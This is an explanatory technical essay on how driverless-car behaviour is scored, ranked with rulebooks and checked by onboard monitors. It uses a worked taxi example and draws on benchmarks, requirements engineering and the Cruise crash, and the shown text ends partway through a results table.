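A weighted sum also allows good behaviour in one respect to make up for a disaster in another. Many benchmarks for driving software prevent this by multiplying. *Driving on Registers* (2026) gives the general form of the score that the NAVSIM benchmark uses, which is a product of penalties for breaking driving rules, times a weighted average of qualities such as comfort and progress. According to NAVSIM's *The Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS)*, version 2 added two penalties, for driving direction and traffic lights, and two terms to the average. *WAM Flow* (2026) writes the version 2 score as

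$$\text{NC}\cdot\text{DAC}\cdot\text{DDC}\cdot\text{TL}\cdot\frac{5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}+5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{LK}+5\,\text{EC}}{22}$$

The score multiplies four factors by an average. The factors cover collisions, staying in the drivable area, driving direction and traffic lights. The average covers time to collision, comfort, progress, lane keeping and a second comfort measure. Every term lies between 0 and 1, and a zero in any of the four factors makes the whole score zero.

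If waiting earns nothing for progress and full marks for everything else, it scores 17/22, or 0.77. If crossing earns half marks for driving direction and nothing for lane keeping, it scores 0.5 × 17/22, or 0.39. Squeezing past scores a perfect 1.00 whatever the weights, because the formula has no term for the gap beside the car.

The developers of CARLA, a driving simulator, run a public leaderboard with a different score. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* defines the driving score on a route as the share of the route completed times an infraction penalty. The current penalty, in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, is

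$$P = \frac{1}{1+\sum_j c_j n_j}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$ and $c_j$ is a coefficient for their severity. Suppose crossing the line has a coefficient of 0.4 and passing too close has 0.25, and the evaluator stops the clock at 25 minutes, when the waiting taxi has covered 7.5 of its 9 km. Waiting then scores 0.83, squeezing past 0.80 and crossing 0.71.

CARLA's earlier penalty reduced the score exponentially with the number of infractions, so developers could gain by making their software stop early. Suppose each infraction multiplied the score by 0.7 and a car would commit four over the full route, evenly spread. It would score 0.240 for finishing and 0.245 for stopping halfway. CARLA changed the formula to prevent this. With a coefficient of 0.43, which makes the first infraction lower the score by about as much as before, the same car scores 0.37 for finishing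 and 0.27 for stopping halfway. The change works as long as infractions are evenly spread. The taxi's only infraction lies directly ahead of it, so it still scores highest by staying where it is.

### Rulebooks

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) rank rules by importance instead of deciding how many minutes a metre is worth. They developed this approach for the cars of nuTonomy, a driverless-vehicle company.

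A rulebook ranks outcomes, which Censi and colleagues call realizations. Each includes the movements of everyone on the scene as well as the car's own. A rule is a function $r$ that gives each realization a violation score of zero or more. The score should still distinguish milder violations from worse ones when the car has to break the rule. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, a score of 0 or 1 would not reward a speeding car for slowing down, so they suggest counting the time spent above the limit. For collisions with people, they suggest the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid hitting someone still brakes. No outcome is forbidden, because sometimes every available outcome is bad.

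A rulebook is a finite set of rules with a pre-order, a ranking that may contain ties and may leave some pairs unranked. The ranking of rules produces a ranking of outcomes. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as outcome $y$ if

$$\text{for every } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ some } r' > r \text{ has } r'(x) < r'(y)$$

Here $r' > r$ means that $r'$ has higher priority than $r$, so wherever $x$ does worse than $y$ on a rule, it must do better on a higher-priority one.

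Suppose the taxi's rulebook ranks clearance and the solid line above punctuality but does not rank those two against each other. Waiting is worse than crossing the line on punctuality but better on the line rule, which matters more, so waiting ranks above crossing. It ranks above squeezing past for the same reason, with clearance as the rule that matters more. Crossing and squeezing past are incomparable, because crossing is worse on the line rule, squeezing past is worse on clearance, and neither rule outranks the other. The rulebook leaves the choice between them open without treating them as equally good.

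Censi and colleagues reach the opposite result in their own blocked-lane example, where staying behind the obstacle is the worst option. They rank a rule against remaining blocked highest, lane keeping and clearance below it, and path length last. The taxi's result therefore depends on where its engineers rank getting past the van. Another rulebook, which ranks clearance first, punctuality second and staying within the line last, makes crossing the line the best option.

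| Method | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (10, 2, 1) | Squeeze (7) | Cross (8) | Wait (9) |
| NAVSIM score | Squeeze (1.00) | Wait (0.77) | Cross (0.39) |
| CARLA score | Wait (0.83) | Squeeze (0.80) | Cross (0.71) |
| Rulebook: clearance and line above punctuality | Wait | Cross and squeeze, incomparable | |
| Rulebook: clearance, punctuality, line | Cross | Wait | Squeeze |

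An engineer can complete a rulebook in stages, using three operations:

- Priority refinement adds a ranking between two rules that had none. Ranking clearance above the line makes crossing better than squeezing past, and the reverse ranking makes it worse.
- Rule aggregation merges rules of equal rank into one, for example by adding them with positive weights. Weights then matter only among rules that somebody has declared equally important.
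- Rule augmentation adds a new rule below all the others, such as one for passenger comfort.

Censi and colleagues prove that none of these operations reverses a strict preference already in the rulebook. Augmentation adds rules only at the bottom because a rule added at the top could reverse any of those preferences. In a planning experiment for a Renault Zoe research car, they tested both rankings of clearance and lane keeping. The car stayed in its lane but passed a stationary vehicle too closely when lane keeping ranked higher, and it crossed the lane boundary when clearance did.

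The nuTonomy production code had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the driving regulations of Massachusetts or Singapore, including details such as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200 rules in roughly a dozen priority groups.

### Collisions in which the car is at fault

Censi and colleagues also split the rule against collisions in two. The higher rule covers collisions that are the car's fault, and the lower one covers collisions that someone else causes.

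In a test of the effect, a planner suddenly detected two vehicles about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, both moving towards the car at 1 m/s. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed about 13 m to stop and a collision was unavoidable. The violation score was the car's expected speed at impact. With a single rule for all collisions, the planner swerved into the opposite lane and hit the vehicle there, because the longer path left more distance for braking. With two rules, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving against the traffic.

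The split protects a driver who has done nothing wrong from a car that swerves into her lane. It also makes the car take a faster impact when the slower one would be its fault. If a rule about energy transferred to human bodies ranked above both parts of the split, the planner might go back to swerving. Fault is a legal judgement, so the engineers have to write a formula that anticipates it. A collision that injures the passenger breaches the safety condition of the example trip whoever caused it, so the split only helps to choose between failures.

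### ScenicRules

To find out whether an order of this kind matches what people consider good driving, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, built a benchmark around a large rulebook. It has 19 objectives:

| Subject | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Collisions | None with vulnerable road users (pedestrians, cyclists and others); none with vehicles |
| Position | Stay in the drivable area, on the correct side of the road, in the lane, and near its centre |
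| Anticipation | Keep enough time to collision with vulnerable road users and with vehicles; slow down when approaching a vulnerable road user |
| Clearance | Keep a distance from vulnerable road users on the road and off it, and from vehicles ahead, to the left and to the right |
| Speed | Stay below the limit |
| Progress | Reach the target area |
| Comfort | Limit jerk, and acceleration lengthwise and sideways |

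Some conditions are formulas in signal temporal logic and others are quantities to minimise. Chang and colleagues sometimes had to improve on robustness as a measure of violation. For the drivable area, they added the area of the car that lies outside to the square of the car's distance from the drivable area, because the first term stops growing once the whole car has left the road.

Nineteen objectives allow more than 10³⁵ possible orders. To make the choice manageable, Chang and colleagues sorted the objectives into seven groups and ranked the groups. Users can change this ranking. For example, an ambulance on duty might rank progress above staying on the correct side of the road, and a car with weak brakes might rank clearance higher.

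The benchmark summarises a drive in one number, the error value. Each objective has the weight $2^{m}$, where $m$ is the number of objectives with lower priority, and the error value is the sum of the weights of all violated objectives. If the taxi's rules, from highest to lowest priority, are collision, clearance, line and punctuality, their weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1. Waiting scores 1, crossing the line scores 2 and squeezing past scores 4. Because the weights are powers of two, breaking one rule adds more to the error value than breaking every rule below it, since 8 is more than 4 + 2 + 1.

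The error value loses some of the rulebook's information. Missing the required clearance by 1 centimetre adds as much to the error as missing it by 70. If the engineer doesn't rank clearance and the line against each other, each has only punctuality below it, so both have a weight of 2. Two outcomes that are incomparable under the rulebook can then get the same error value and be treated as a tie.

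#### Agreement with human preferences

Chang and colleagues compared the rulebook with the Reasonable Crowd dataset, in which people chose between pairs of trajectories in 92 driving scenarios. The rulebook agreed with the majority preference on 80.9 per cent of the pairs. Tuning the rules' thresholds on part of the data raised its agreement to 81.8 per cent. A random forest, the best of the models that earlier researchers had trained on the data, reached 82.3 per cent. Individual annotators typically agreed with the overall preference about 84 per cent of the time, so people's differing preferences may account for much of the remaining disagreement.

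This is good support for ranking safety-critical rules first and road compliance second, as the baseline rulebook did. It provides no evidence about the choice between waiting and passing the van, because Chang and colleagues left out progress and comfort due to limitations of the dataset. They argue that including these rules would do no harm, since progress and comfort rank last. The taxi's passenger would question whether people want that ranking.

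A separate order for each scenario raised agreement to about 86 per cent. Some increase was certain, because the search kept whichever order agreed best with the annotators. One of the changes was for a scenario in which several pedestrians walked close to the car. The baseline order favoured a lane change to restore clearance, but most annotators wanted the car to keep its course, because the pedestrians had caused the problem. Chang and colleagues suggest that distinguishing between violations by who starts them could prevent such errors. This would apply the idea behind the at-fault rule to clearance.

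Small changes in the wording of rules also affected the results. When the rule about the correct side of the road tested only the centre of the car instead of its whole outline, the rulebook's preference changed on 69 pairs and agreement fell from 81.0 to 79.0 per cent. Another variant, which changed how the program decided whether a vehicle was in front or to one side, raised agreement slightly but changed the deciding rule in 251 comparisons, so rulebooks with similar scores can rank outcomes for different reasons.

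#### Failures in two driving agents

The benchmark then tested two simple driving agents in simulation, a rule-based planner that followed a given path and a policy trained by reinforcement learning. They drove in 200 common scenarios and in 27 near-accidents based on collision reports from California. For each scenario, a search program tried 30 combinations of speeds, distances and other settings to look for failures. The error values below run from 0 (no rule broken) to 1 (every rule broken).

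| Scenarios | Agent | Mean error value | Runs that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | Rule-based | 0.127 | 76.6% |
| | Trained | 0.134 | 96.9% |
| Common, with vulnerable road users | Rule-based | 0.124 | 86.4% |
| | Trained | 0.161 | 97.7% |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | Rule-based | 0.470 | 99.3% |
| | Trained | 0.252 | 96.5% |
| Near-accident, with vulnerable road users | Rule-based | 0.265 | 98.0% |
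| | Trained | 0.105 | 92.7% |

In the near-accidents without vulnerable road users, both agents broke a rule in almost every run, but the rule-based planner's mean error value was nearly twice as high. Counting only the failed runs would have hidden this difference. The search also found different kinds of failure within a single scenario, in which the car drove straight through a junction while an oncoming vehicle turned left. One run ended in a collision, and in another the car swerved out of the drivable area.

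The percentages are not failure rates for everyday driving, because the program searched for situations in which the agents would break rules, and a violation can be minor. They also show little about commercial driverless cars, which are far more complex than either agent.

### How planners use the order

A benchmark ranks completed drives, whereas a planner has to find the best trajectory before the car moves. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) describes a planner that first looks for a trajectory that satisfies every rule. If there isn't one, the planner relaxes the lowest-priority group of rules and minimises the violation. If that fails, it relaxes only the next group up, then both together, and so on. The method requires a complete order, in which any two rules are either ranked or tied.

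Xiao and colleagues tested their ranking of eight rules on three street scenes. In the first, the car could not keep its distance from a moving vehicle and a parked one without breaking the lowest-ranked rule, which set a minimum speed, so it slowed down. In the third, the planner stopped the car behind a parked vehicle, which again broke only the minimum-speed rule. This was the best outcome under the ranking, but they thought it might be undesirable. They relaxed the lane-keeping and comfort rules as well, and the car drove around the parked vehicle, slightly crossing the lane boundary. This second solution is worse under their ranking, so the ranking evidently lacked something they wanted, such as a stronger rule against remaining blocked.

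The same method can judge a finished trajectory, which passes only if the planner can't find a better one, so the verdict depends on what was possible at the time. The taxi that waits for the van breaks its arrival rule, but it passes if every alternative would break a more important rule.

Halder and colleagues also use a complete order, but search for the best trajectory in a single optimisation. They divide each violation score into numbered intervals and pack the numbers into one binary number, with the most important rule in the leading digits. In their example, a car approaches a broken-down vehicle. Collision avoidance ranks first and has one binary digit, progress has three, and lane keeping has two. The cost is therefore

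$$s = 32\,c_{\text{collision}} + 4\,c_{\text{progress}} + c_{\text{lane}}$$

A trajectory that passes the vehicle and returns to its lane has the interval numbers 0, 1 and 1 and costs 5. Passing without returning costs 6 or 7, depending on how far the car stays out of its lane. Staying in the lane but making little progress has the numbers 0, 5 and 0 and costs 20, and a collision costs 48. As in ScenicRules, powers of two preserve the priority order, but here the cost also reflects how serious each violation is.

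Ordinary robustness would give two of these trajectories the same score, because it measures only the worst moment. A car that crosses the boundary by half a metre and returns scores the same as one that crosses the same distance and stays there. Halder and colleagues therefore combine the size of a violation with its duration.

They tested the effect of the intervals in 10,000 random scenarios, using a simple mathematical system with eight ranked requirements. Coarse intervals could change the result. In one scenario with five intervals per requirement, the solution violated the second requirement more than necessary to satisfy the third. The average error relative to the exact order fell as the intervals became finer.

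### When a tiny gain outweighs a long delay

A strict order does not always give the ranking people want, because any improvement on a higher rule outweighs any loss on the rules below it. Halder and colleagues give the example of two trajectories with violation scores of (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2). The first wins because it is better by 0.001 on the more important rule, even though it is far worse on the other. In a similar scenario from Xiao and colleagues, a hand-drawn trajectory failed because it violated the required clearance from a moving vehicle by a score of 0.01. The alternative that beat it kept the clearance but violated the minimum-speed rule by a score of 0.742.

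Halder and colleagues reply that intervals remove the problem. Exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 km/h is practically the same as exceeding it by 1 km/h, so both can go in one interval, and the lower rules then decide which outcome ranks higher. This works when both outcomes break the higher rule. But in their scheme the lowest interval contains only perfect compliance. If the taxi could pass the van with 98 cm to spare instead of the required metre, that outcome would fall into the next interval, and waiting nine minutes would still rank higher. The experiment with finer intervals doesn't answer the objection either, since it measures how closely the result matches the strict order.

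A better remedy for the taxi is to change the rule, for instance by counting only clearances below 90 cm as violations. The engineer could also give clearance and punctuality equal rank and merge them, but would then need weights for those two again. Xiao and colleagues accept that their test might fail too many trajectories over slight differences, and suggest a "provisional pass" that leads to further investigation.

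None of these remedies entirely removes the cliff edge. With a 90 cm threshold, an 89 cm gap still counts as worse than any delay. The difficulty is greatest for risk, because Censi and colleagues' rules score outcomes, but a planner has to act before it knows the outcome, and every journey carries some chance of a collision. If the top rule scored that chance and counted every fraction of a per cent, the taxi would never set off. Somebody has to decide how much risk to treat as zero, and that decision trades safety against arrival, even if it is written into the rulebook as a threshold.

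### Who may set the order

Chang and colleagues describe a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, and interpret this as ranking passenger comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. Passengers may welcome that ranking, but oncoming drivers had no say in it. The same objection applies to any ranking, because engineers have no mandate to decide whose interests come first.

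Censi and colleagues largely agree. They always rank the safety of people first and regard almost everything below it as open to discussion. They think national or global regulations should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after an informed public debate, leaving the rest to manufacturers. The three operations suit this division because a regulator could publish a short rulebook that ranks only a few rules, and manufacturers could complete it without reversing any preference it contains.

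Such a rulebook needs a regulator willing to write it, and existing regulation settles only parts of the order. The European Union, for example, bans ranking the lives of people outside the vehicle below those of its occupants. Learning the order from human preferences would avoid waiting for a regulator, but majority preference has no more legal authority than common driving habits. Preferences also vary with the scenario, as Chang and colleagues found, so a single public decision would not be enough.

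The taxi should wait rather than cross the solid line, unless the law contains an exception for obstructions. The operator can apologise or pay for a late arrival, but it has no authority to rank punctuality above the rule against crossing the line. The law may not specify other limits, such as whether 30 cm is enough room beside a parked van. In those cases the manufacturer has to choose, and it can at least publish its choice.

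Halder and colleagues propose that a remote operator or an automated verification system should approve any deliberate violation before the car carries it out. Without approval, the car should perform a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. The approver can judge only from the information the car supplies, so an error in the measured gap or a missed line marking would affect the approval as well as the plan.

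## What the vehicle can detect for itself

The taxi can check a success condition for itself only if its sensors, maps and radio messages provide enough information to tell whether the condition has been met. Better software cannot make up for missing information. An onboard monitor cannot detect what the sensors missed, and neither can a remote approver who sees only the taxi's measurements.

### A test for local detectability

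A property is locally detectable if the onboard trace alone is enough to decide it. To state this exactly, let $T$ be the set of traces that could occur, and let $O(x)$ be the onboard trace that the vehicle records when the full trace is $x$. A property $P$ is locally detectable if

$$\text{for all } x, y \in T:\quad O(x)=O(y)\ \Rightarrow\ \big(x \text{ satisfies } P \iff y \text{ satisfies } P\big)$$

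A property is locally detectable only if it gives the same verdict on any two traces in which the vehicle records the same data. One pair of traces that breaks this rule shows that the property is not locally detectable. Suppose the taxi pulls over too late, and the ambulance gets past and turns a corner. The patient reaches hospital in time in one trace and dies on the way in the other. The taxi records the same data in both, so no program that reads only those data can decide whether the delay harmed her.

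*Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes on monitoring, uses indistinguishable runs in the same way to define what an observer can know. In one example, an observer sees a signal but not a secret event. Every sequence of observations is compatible with a run in which the secret event never happened, so the observer can never establish that it did. Likewise, the taxi cannot establish from its own observations that a crash happened around the corner behind it.

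Under this definition, whether something is detectable depends on what the sensors record, not on the software that interprets the recordings. If a camera captures the school bus's stop arm but the software misses it, the arm was detectable but the taxi did not detect it. Better software can fix that, but if a lorry hides the arm from the camera, the taxi needs another sensor or a message from the bus.

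The verdict also depends on which traces count as possible. Suppose the taxi's camera detects the bus's red lights but not its arm. If we assume the lights flash exactly when the arm is out, the taxi can tell from the lights whether the arm is out, because no possible trace has one without the other. If a lamp is broken, the assumption is false and the taxi's conclusion may be wrong.

### Requirements on the world and specifications for the machine

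Assumptions like the one about the lights have a defined role in the theory of software requirements that Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave developed in the 1990s. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, separates the machine that engineers build from its environment, the part of the world in which customers want to see an effect. The two interact only through shared phenomena, which are events and states that belong to both, such as the state of a switch that a passing lift presses and a computer reads.

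A requirement R is a condition on the environment. A specification S is a condition on the shared phenomena alone, so that a programmer can meet it without knowing anything else about the world. An environment assertion E, often called a domain assumption, states what is true of the environment whatever the machine does. The engineer has to show that R follows from the other two:

$$E, S \vdash R$$

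Jackson's lift example shows how meeting a requirement depends on both a specification and a domain assumption. The requirement is that the rising lift should stop level with a floor, but the computer cannot sense the lift's exact position. It can sense a switch that turns on when the lift is 8.25 inches below the floor, and it can turn off the motor. The specification is to turn off the motor when the switch turns on. The domain assumption is that the lift then coasts another 8 inches, so it stops a quarter of an inch below the floor. If the brakes wear and the lift coasts for 12 inches, the computer still meets its specification, but the lift stops 3.75 inches above the floor and passengers trip over the step.

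The requirement for the taxi at the school bus is to stand still while the arm is out. The specification might be to hold the brakes while the perception software reports an extended arm ahead. The domain assumption is that the software reports the arm whenever it is out and the taxi is close enough for the rule to apply. By the company's account, the Waymo car approached a bus from an angle at which the stop signal was not visible. It could have met such a specification and still broken the law.

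Some of the formulas for German traffic law depend on assumed values that the vehicle cannot measure. The formula for safe following distance, for example, assumes a maximum braking rate for the vehicle ahead. If that vehicle can brake harder than assumed, a monitor can apply the formula accurately and still judge an unsafe gap to be safe.

Jackson observes that people may disagree about whether one car hit another, but not about whether someone pressed a key on a keyboard, because engineers designed the keyboard to remove the doubt. Terms for the outside world therefore need designations. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, drawing on Zave and Jackson, defines a designation as an informal description of what a basic formal term means. "The arm is out" needs a designation because the arm passes through every angle between folded and extended.

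Zave summarises her 1997 paper with Jackson, *Four dark corners of requirements engineering*, by saying that for requirements the environment is "the only thing". This is a strong claim, but it fits the taxi, because the passenger, the children and the ambulance crew care about what happens on the street. The taxi's internal reports matter to them only for their effect on what happens there.

Some requirements are impossible for any machine to meet in a given environment. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. With ordinary buttons and doors, no program can do this, because the computer cannot detect who pressed which button. Meeting the requirement means changing the environment. Likewise, a city that wants every taxi to obey stop arms in fog could fit its buses with radios that broadcast the arm's position.

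### Sorting the four conditions

Each success condition depends on several facts, and some are much easier to establish from inside the taxi than others.

| Condition | Fact to establish | Detectable on board? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Time and place of arrival | Nearly always | A clock, satellite positioning and a map are enough |
| Law | The taxi's own speed | Nearly always | Wheel sensors measure it |
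| Law | Traffic signals, stop arms, temporary closures, police directions | Depends on perception | The software has to find and interpret them, and something may block the view |
| Safety | Contact with a person or object | Usually | Motion sensors and cameras register most impacts, but may miss a light touch |
| Safety | Injury to the passenger | Sometimes | Pain may start after the trip |
| Third parties | Free width for the ambulance | Usually | The taxi can measure the street beside it once it has recognised the ambulance |
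| Third parties | A crash behind the taxi | Usually not | It may happen out of range or after the taxi has left |
| Third parties | Effect of the delay on the patient | No | The onboard trace is the same whether she recovers or not |
| Safety, third parties | Whether the taxi caused a harm | Not from the trace alone | The answer depends on what would have happened otherwise |
| Any | A rate, such as 95 per cent of rides on time | No | The answer depends on other trips |

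The taxi needs outside information to establish even the easiest facts. It can measure its speed, but to check whether that speed is legal, it has to read the limit from a map or a sign, and the map may not include a temporary limit at roadworks. Police directions are harder still, because the taxi has to interpret a gesture and also decide whether the person making it is an officer.

The question of cause is the only one in the table that better sensors would not answer. Suppose the taxi brakes hard for the delivery van, the car behind stops in time, and a third car runs into that one. A rear camera may record the whole crash. But if the third driver was looking at her phone, she might have hit the same car at the next red light. Even the full trace records only what happened, so an investigator has to compare it with a model of what would have happened if the taxi had braked gently.

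An onboard monitor can replace this question with a simpler test of whether other vehicles are disturbed. *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses a "No Changes" principle, under which a car should not cause other vehicles to change their behaviour. It counts another vehicle as disturbed if that vehicle brakes at more than 0.7 m/s² or leaves its usual position in the lane. The paper applies this test and a second one for collision risk to drone recordings of Chinese traffic, to look for thresholds that a car could check for itself.

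No threshold cleanly separated acceptable manoeuvres from bad ones. For lane changes, the chosen minimum gap to the vehicle behind flagged 160 acceptable manoeuvres and missed 8 bad ones. For left turns across oncoming traffic, a minimum time difference of 3.4 seconds flagged 9 acceptable turns and missed 42 bad ones. Drivers vary too much for the gap alone to predict who will brake. The test also cannot distinguish a driver who brakes because of the lane change from one who was about to brake anyway.

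### True, false and not yet known

Many monitors have a third verdict, usually written "?", because what has happened so far is often not enough to decide between "true" and "false". *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) gives the standard rule that a monitor may report "true" or "false" only if nothing that happens later can change the verdict. Until then, it reports "?".

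The lecture notes extend this rule to an observer who sees only part of what happens. The verdict is "true" if the observations so far establish that the property holds, "false" if they establish that it does not, and "?" otherwise. The verdict can be "?" because the deciding event has not happened yet, or because it happened where the sensors could not register it, in which case waiting does not help.

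Suppose the taxi waits correctly at the bus in minute 8, gives way to the ambulance in minute 17 and arrives in minute 24 without touching anything. From the onboard trace alone, a monitor could report:

| Property | Minute 10 | Minute 24 | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stood still while the first bus's arm was out | True | True | True |
| Passenger arrives within 25 minutes | ? | True | True |
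| No contact during the trip | ? | True | True |
| Passenger uninjured | ? | ? | ? |
| Ambulance's delay harmed nobody | ? | ? | ? |

A trip succeeds only if every condition holds, so one failed condition is enough to make the whole trip a failure. As long as it is unknown whether a third party was harmed, the taxi can establish that a trip failed but not that it succeeded. An operator that reports every trip without a detected failure as a success is therefore including trips whose outcome is unknown.

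The third verdict, "?", also solves a problem with the finite-trace convention, which counts the passenger as late if the data logger fails in the twentieth minute. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) argues for keeping the logic's original meaning, defined over infinite runs, even though a monitor observes only a finite beginning. The verdict stays at "?" because some continuations of the broken recording meet the deadline and others miss it.

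### When perception is wrong

A monitor that sees only part of the trace can still give correct verdicts. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) proves that any definite verdict from such a monitor matches the verdict of one that sees the complete trace, although the limited monitor reaches definite verdicts less often.

This holds only if the visible part is accurate, and perception software can be wrong about what is in plain view. Manas and colleagues describe tiny changes to an image that make a neural network mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. The monitor then receives a definite but false value, and a correct formula produces a wrong verdict. Leahy and colleagues say it is unclear how to verify that an autonomous system's internal picture of its surroundings is correct.

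The bus rule shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a taxi fleet meets 10,000 buses with their arms out. The perception software misses the arm for the whole approach at 2 per cent of them, and the taxi drives past. A fault in the planning software makes the taxi drive past 0.5 per cent of the others. The monitor uses the same perception software as the planner.

| | Arm detected | Arm missed | Total |
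|---|---|---|---|
| Buses | 9,800 | 200 | 10,000 |
| Taxi drives past | 49 | 200 | 249 |
| Violations that the monitor reports | 49 | 0 | 49 |

The monitor finds 49 of 249 violations, about 20 per cent, even though the software behind it detects 98 per cent of arms. The same mistake that makes the taxi break the rule also hides the violation, because a rule that begins "if the arm is out" counts as satisfied when the software reports no arm. With a miss rate $m$ and a planning-fault rate $f$, the share of violations found is

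$$\frac{(1-m)f}{(1-m)f+m}$$

If the engineers fixed the planning fault completely, $f$ would fall to zero and the monitor would report perfect compliance, but the taxis would still drive past 200 buses. A separate detector with its own camera and the same 2 per cent miss rate would find about 244 of the 249 violations if its errors were independent of the first detector's. But low sun or heavy rain would often make both detectors miss the same bus.

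Mistakes also persist over time. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's software keeps tracking the vehicle through short gaps in detection, but loses it after nine missed detections in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. If the detector missed one image in ten at random, the probability of fourteen misses in a row would be 1 in 100 trillion. But glare that spoils one image usually spoils the next as well, so the risk depends more on how long misses last than on how common they are.

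One remedy is for the perception software to report its own uncertainty. Manas and colleagues describe conformal prediction, a statistical method that outputs a set of possible labels guaranteed to contain the correct one with a chosen frequency. If the set for the arm contains both "out" and "folded", the monitor can report "?" and the taxi can slow down until it gets a better view. Large sets would make the taxi slow down constantly, but one refinement in the survey reduced this uncertainty by up to 80 per cent on driving data while keeping the guarantee.

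Another method in the survey uses the rest of the scene to infer objects that the sensors missed, as a driver might expect a child after seeing a ball. Its first guess was right 87 per cent of the time on two driving datasets. Such guesses are a useful reason for caution, but a monitor that treated them as observations would be wrong roughly one time in eight.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

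On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car braked, ran into her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about 6 m at up to 12 km/h. She survived with serious injuries.

The car had detected a collision, but Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for the company, found that the software had lost track of the pedestrian's position and wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. After a minor side impact, moving out of traffic is usually sensible, because a stopped car blocks the road and may be hit again. In Jackson's terms, the car followed a reasonable specification, but the assumption that the software could identify what the car had hit was false.

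Exponent found that the pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible to one of the car's side cameras from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. The car could therefore have checked the criterion "nobody is under the car" from its own data in this case, but the software that interpreted the images failed. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

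Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software so that they would stay where they were after such a crash. Their behaviour therefore depends less on classifying the crash correctly, but a car that stops after a scraped mirror may block a lane to other traffic until somebody clears it.

### Experiments with onboard monitors

Yu and colleagues' monitor checks whether a vehicle is obeying traffic law while it drives. They divided 25 articles of Chinese traffic regulations into 93 smaller rules, and selected six of the articles for their experiments. Each rule has a trigger and a test. For example, the following-distance rule is triggered when the car is on a motorway below 100 km/h with another vehicle ahead in its lane, and the test is that the gap exceeds 50 m. The monitor evaluates the test only when the trigger is true, which saves computing time and stops it from applying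 a rule in the wrong situation.

The researchers installed the monitor in a self-driving commercial vehicle and staged three violations on a test road. In the first, the vehicle approached a slower one from 60 m behind. The monitor reported a violation when the gap fell to 50 m, after 23.3 seconds, and withdrew it at 32.5 seconds, when the vehicle changed lanes. In the other two, the monitor reported an illegal lane change and a vehicle that stayed on a lane line for six seconds. The six-second wait before the lane-line report came from the rule's definition, since a round of computation took about 1.3 milliseconds.

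Tests with three staged violations show that the monitor works, but they do not measure its detection rate on ordinary roads. The monitor received its information about other vehicles from the driving system over an in-vehicle network. Yu and colleagues want it to provide independent evidence for regulators, but it would share the perception errors of the vehicle it checks.

Triggers can also be too broad. On drone recordings of motorways, the monitor found that 95 per cent of the vehicles it checked broke the speed rule, largely because traffic was moving below the minimum speed. A trigger that excluded congestion would have prevented most of these verdicts.

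*Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a larger field test that avoided the perception problem by adding simulated traffic to real roads. Researchers put a monitor in the boot of the test car and sent it data on the movements of the car and the virtual road users, whose exact positions were known because a computer had generated them. Experts checked the monitor's results and found them accurate.

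More than half of the 20 driving systems failed to give way properly to road users with priority, including emergency vehicles, oncoming traffic and pedestrians at marked crossings. The researchers suspect that many systems treat other road users only as objects of a certain size, without representing who has priority. If so, a taxi could measure an ambulance's position perfectly but still process it as just another large vehicle, without detecting that it must make room.

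#### Correcting the plan before a violation

A monitor that reports a violation after the fact helps investigators but can't prevent the violation. Runtime enforcement changes the vehicle's plan when a violation seems likely. *REDriver* (2024) does this for Apollo, an open driving platform from the Chinese company Baidu. It calculates the planned trajectory's robustness, which is the margin by which it satisfies a traffic rule, and adjusts the plan if that margin is too small.

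One system for enforcing traffic laws was tested on 13 Chinese laws with many sub-rules. On one sub-rule for traffic lights, the share of successful runs rose by 35 percentage points. The system could not enforce some other sub-rules, including those on turn signals and warning lights, because it lacked support for them. To enforce a rule, the vehicle has to control the relevant action as well as detect the situation.

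Margins can have different units, as in the example trip, so the same threshold can be strict for a distance and lax for a speed. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) presents ProbGuard, a monitor that uses probabilities instead. At each moment, the monitor uses data from Apollo's perception and positioning software to answer a few yes-or-no questions about speed, traffic lights and nearby vehicles. Each combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard counts how often the car moved from one state to another in recorded runs and uses these counts to estimate the chance that the current run will stay free of violations. It raises an alarm when that chance falls below a threshold.

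Rules with a deadline also need a countdown. For example, when a yellow light and a stop line appear ahead, the monitor gives the car 10 seconds to stop, counted in 100 steps of 0.1 seconds. If the countdown reaches zero, that counts as a violation, so the program can estimate its probability the same way it estimates the probability of a collision.

Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on seven simulated scenarios that ended in a violation, and measured how many seconds before the violation each alarm came. They also ran it on safe drives to count false alarms.

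| Scenario | ProbGuard, threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 | *REDriver*, strictest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
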